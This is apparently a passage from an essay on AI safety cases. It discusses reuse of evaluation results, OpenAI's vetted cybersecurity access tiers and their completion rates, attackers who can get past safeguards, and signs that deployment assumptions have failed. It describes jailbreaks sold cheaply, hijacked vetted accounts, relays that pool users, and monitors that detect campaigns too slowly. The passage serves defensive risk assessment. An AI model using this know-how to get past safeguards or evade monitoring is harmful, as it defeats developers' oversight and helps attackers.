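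The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), guidance that grew out of European smartcard certification, lets evaluators reuse a component's report for at most 18 months. If a product is built on a chain of components, the limit applies to the oldest report. The certification body can demand a new assessment sooner after a major change in attack methods. The base component also needs a valid certificate, normally at a level at least as high as the one claimed for the whole product.

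A hosted model would be the base component, and the deployer's product would be the dependent one. Suppose a laboratory evaluates a model in January 2026 and a cloud host's version of it in December 2026. If a deployer's evaluator submits results in August 2027, the deployer couldn't reuse the laboratory's evaluations, because the first report would be 19 months old, even though the second would be only eight months old.

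Most of these rules suit AI models well. A deployer shouldn't advertise resistance to experts if the developer tested only against novices. Testing the whole product is important because a deployer may add what the developer left out. For example, a tool that searches scientific papers could supply the knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out of their models.

Eighteen months is much too long for AI models, however. That period suits chips that nobody can change after manufacture and attack methods that a small community of experts tracks. AI safeguards and the tools for attacking them change much faster. It would make more sense for results to expire when the model or safeguards change, when a clearly stronger attacker model appears, or after a few months, whichever comes first.

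### Vetted access

Some people have good reasons to want help that a developer refuses to most customers. For example, a security researcher may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Under *vetted access*, a developer gives approved people more of this help, and their attacker class depends on who they are.

OpenAI runs such a programme for cybersecurity, called Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models complete requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary customers. For members of Daybreak Blue, the defenders' tier, OpenAI removed the guardrails around the model, but the model itself still refused almost all the requests and completed only 2.0%. Members of Daybreak Red got a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained for security work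 and to refuse less often. It completed 95.0%.

The company produced these figures itself, using its own set of requests. They cover plain requests, so they don't show how much a Blue member could get with a jailbreak now that the model's refusals are the only safeguard.

OpenAI extended this approach to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. When it announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold, it planned to release the model widely but to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to Daybreak Blue. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk than from ordinary customers. In November, OpenAI announced GPT‑6 Cyber, a specialised successor offered first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers.

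A query limit has no role in this kind of contract. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. At a thousand tokens per attempt, that is 300,000 times the budget in the novice contract. The developer instead assumes that the approved person is the one using the account, that their work is authorised, and that they don't pass the results to anyone who would misuse them.

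| Assumption about the vetted user | What supports it | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The approved person is using the account | Identity checks; hardware security keys, compulsory for individual members since September 2026 | A colleague borrows the key |
| The work is authorised | Signed legal statements, restrictions on use and monitoring | The user lies about who owns the system |
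| The results stay with the user | Monitoring, only in part | The user publishes or sells an exploit, or someone steals it |

The consequences of a failure are also larger. A novice who breaks the ordinary contract still has to get past the safeguards, while someone who takes over a Red account has a model that complies with almost everything. The programme has thousands of members, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). If 5,000 people held Red access and one in a thousand lost control of their account each year, attackers would take over five accounts a year. A safety case for vetted access should therefore include estimates of how often accounts are taken over and how quickly the developer would notice.

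### Attackers outside the class

A critic who accepts the whole novice contract can still correctly object that stronger attackers exist. Repeating that the contract covers only novices doesn't answer the objection, because the top claim in the safety case concerns the total risk that the assistant adds. The writer of the case therefore has to estimate how many stronger attackers there are and how much the assistant would help them.

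Clymer and colleagues' model can include the extra terms. Continuing the invented example, suppose the threshold allows 0.1 additional successes a year and novices add 0.05. A skilled criminal group succeeds 10% of the time without the assistant and 15% with it, because the group can get past the safeguards, so each attempt by such a group adds another 0.05. With one attempt a year, the case just meets the threshold. With two, it fails, even though every condition in the novice contract still holds.

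A state programme might succeed 60% of the time without the assistant and 61% with it, so the assistant would add only one percentage point. The attackers who matter most to the estimate may therefore be those of middling capability, who can beat the safeguards but still need the help. Anthropic used a similar argument to exclude the strongest thieves from its security standard. A safety case that uses this argument has to include a number that others can dispute. A developer can't estimate that number well alone, since police and intelligence agencies know more about how many such groups exist.

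The estimate also depends on what else attackers can use. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. If an open model already gives the criminal group its 15%, the hosted assistant adds nothing, and its safeguards mostly inconvenience defenders. The restriction is justified if only the hosted model has the ability in question, because the group would then gain from using it.

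A government or company can also reduce the harm from a successful attack, for example by hardening critical infrastructure. Clymer and colleagues leave such measures out of their case but note that their model can represent them as a lower chance of success or less damage per success. These measures help against attackers of every class, unlike a limit on queries.

### Noticing that an assumption has failed

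Before release, the developer should write down what it would expect to see if each assumption were false, and what it would then do.

| Assumption | Signs that it has failed |
|---|---|
| One person makes at most 1,000 attempts a month | Groups of accounts that behave alike; a falling price for working accounts; relays that advertise the model |
| Nobody outside has the weights | Unexplained copying or transfers; the model on offer from someone with no licence to host it |
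| Attackers are novices without a ready-made attack | A universal jailbreak for sale at less than a novice's budget; a fall in the red team's hours |
| The number of serious attempts is as estimated | A rise in flagged requests on the relevant subjects; new information from police or intelligence agencies |
| Vetted users are who they claim to be | Use from unfamiliar devices or at odd hours; work on systems outside the approved scope |

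Some of these signs appear only if the developer looks for them. It could buy access through a relay, send distinctive requests and see which accounts they arrive from. Clymer and colleagues already let their red team search black markets for jailbreaks during deployment, with a budget similar to a novice's. Their hypothetical developer also buys a jailbreak if the price falls to what a novice might pay, which lets it patch the flaw. The price thus shows directly whether a novice can now obtain an attack that once needed an expert.

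The monitoring has to work from the day a model is released. When Anthropic released a new model during one company's campaign to copy Claude's abilities, the company moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A monitor that needs weeks of ordinary traffic before it can recognise unusual behaviour would miss the start of such a campaign.

A lack of signs that an assumption has failed is weaker evidence than it seems, because a private jailbreak, a careful thief and a relay that avoids drawing attention all leave few traces. The two months of slack in Clymer and colleagues' simulation run out whether or not anyone notices the failure. The developer can measure how long it takes to notice by having a team deliberately break one of the assumptions, for example by pooling users behind test accounts, and recording how many days pass before an alarm. If detection takes longer than the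 simulation allows, the one-month rule doesn't keep the risk below T, however quickly the developer responds afterwards.
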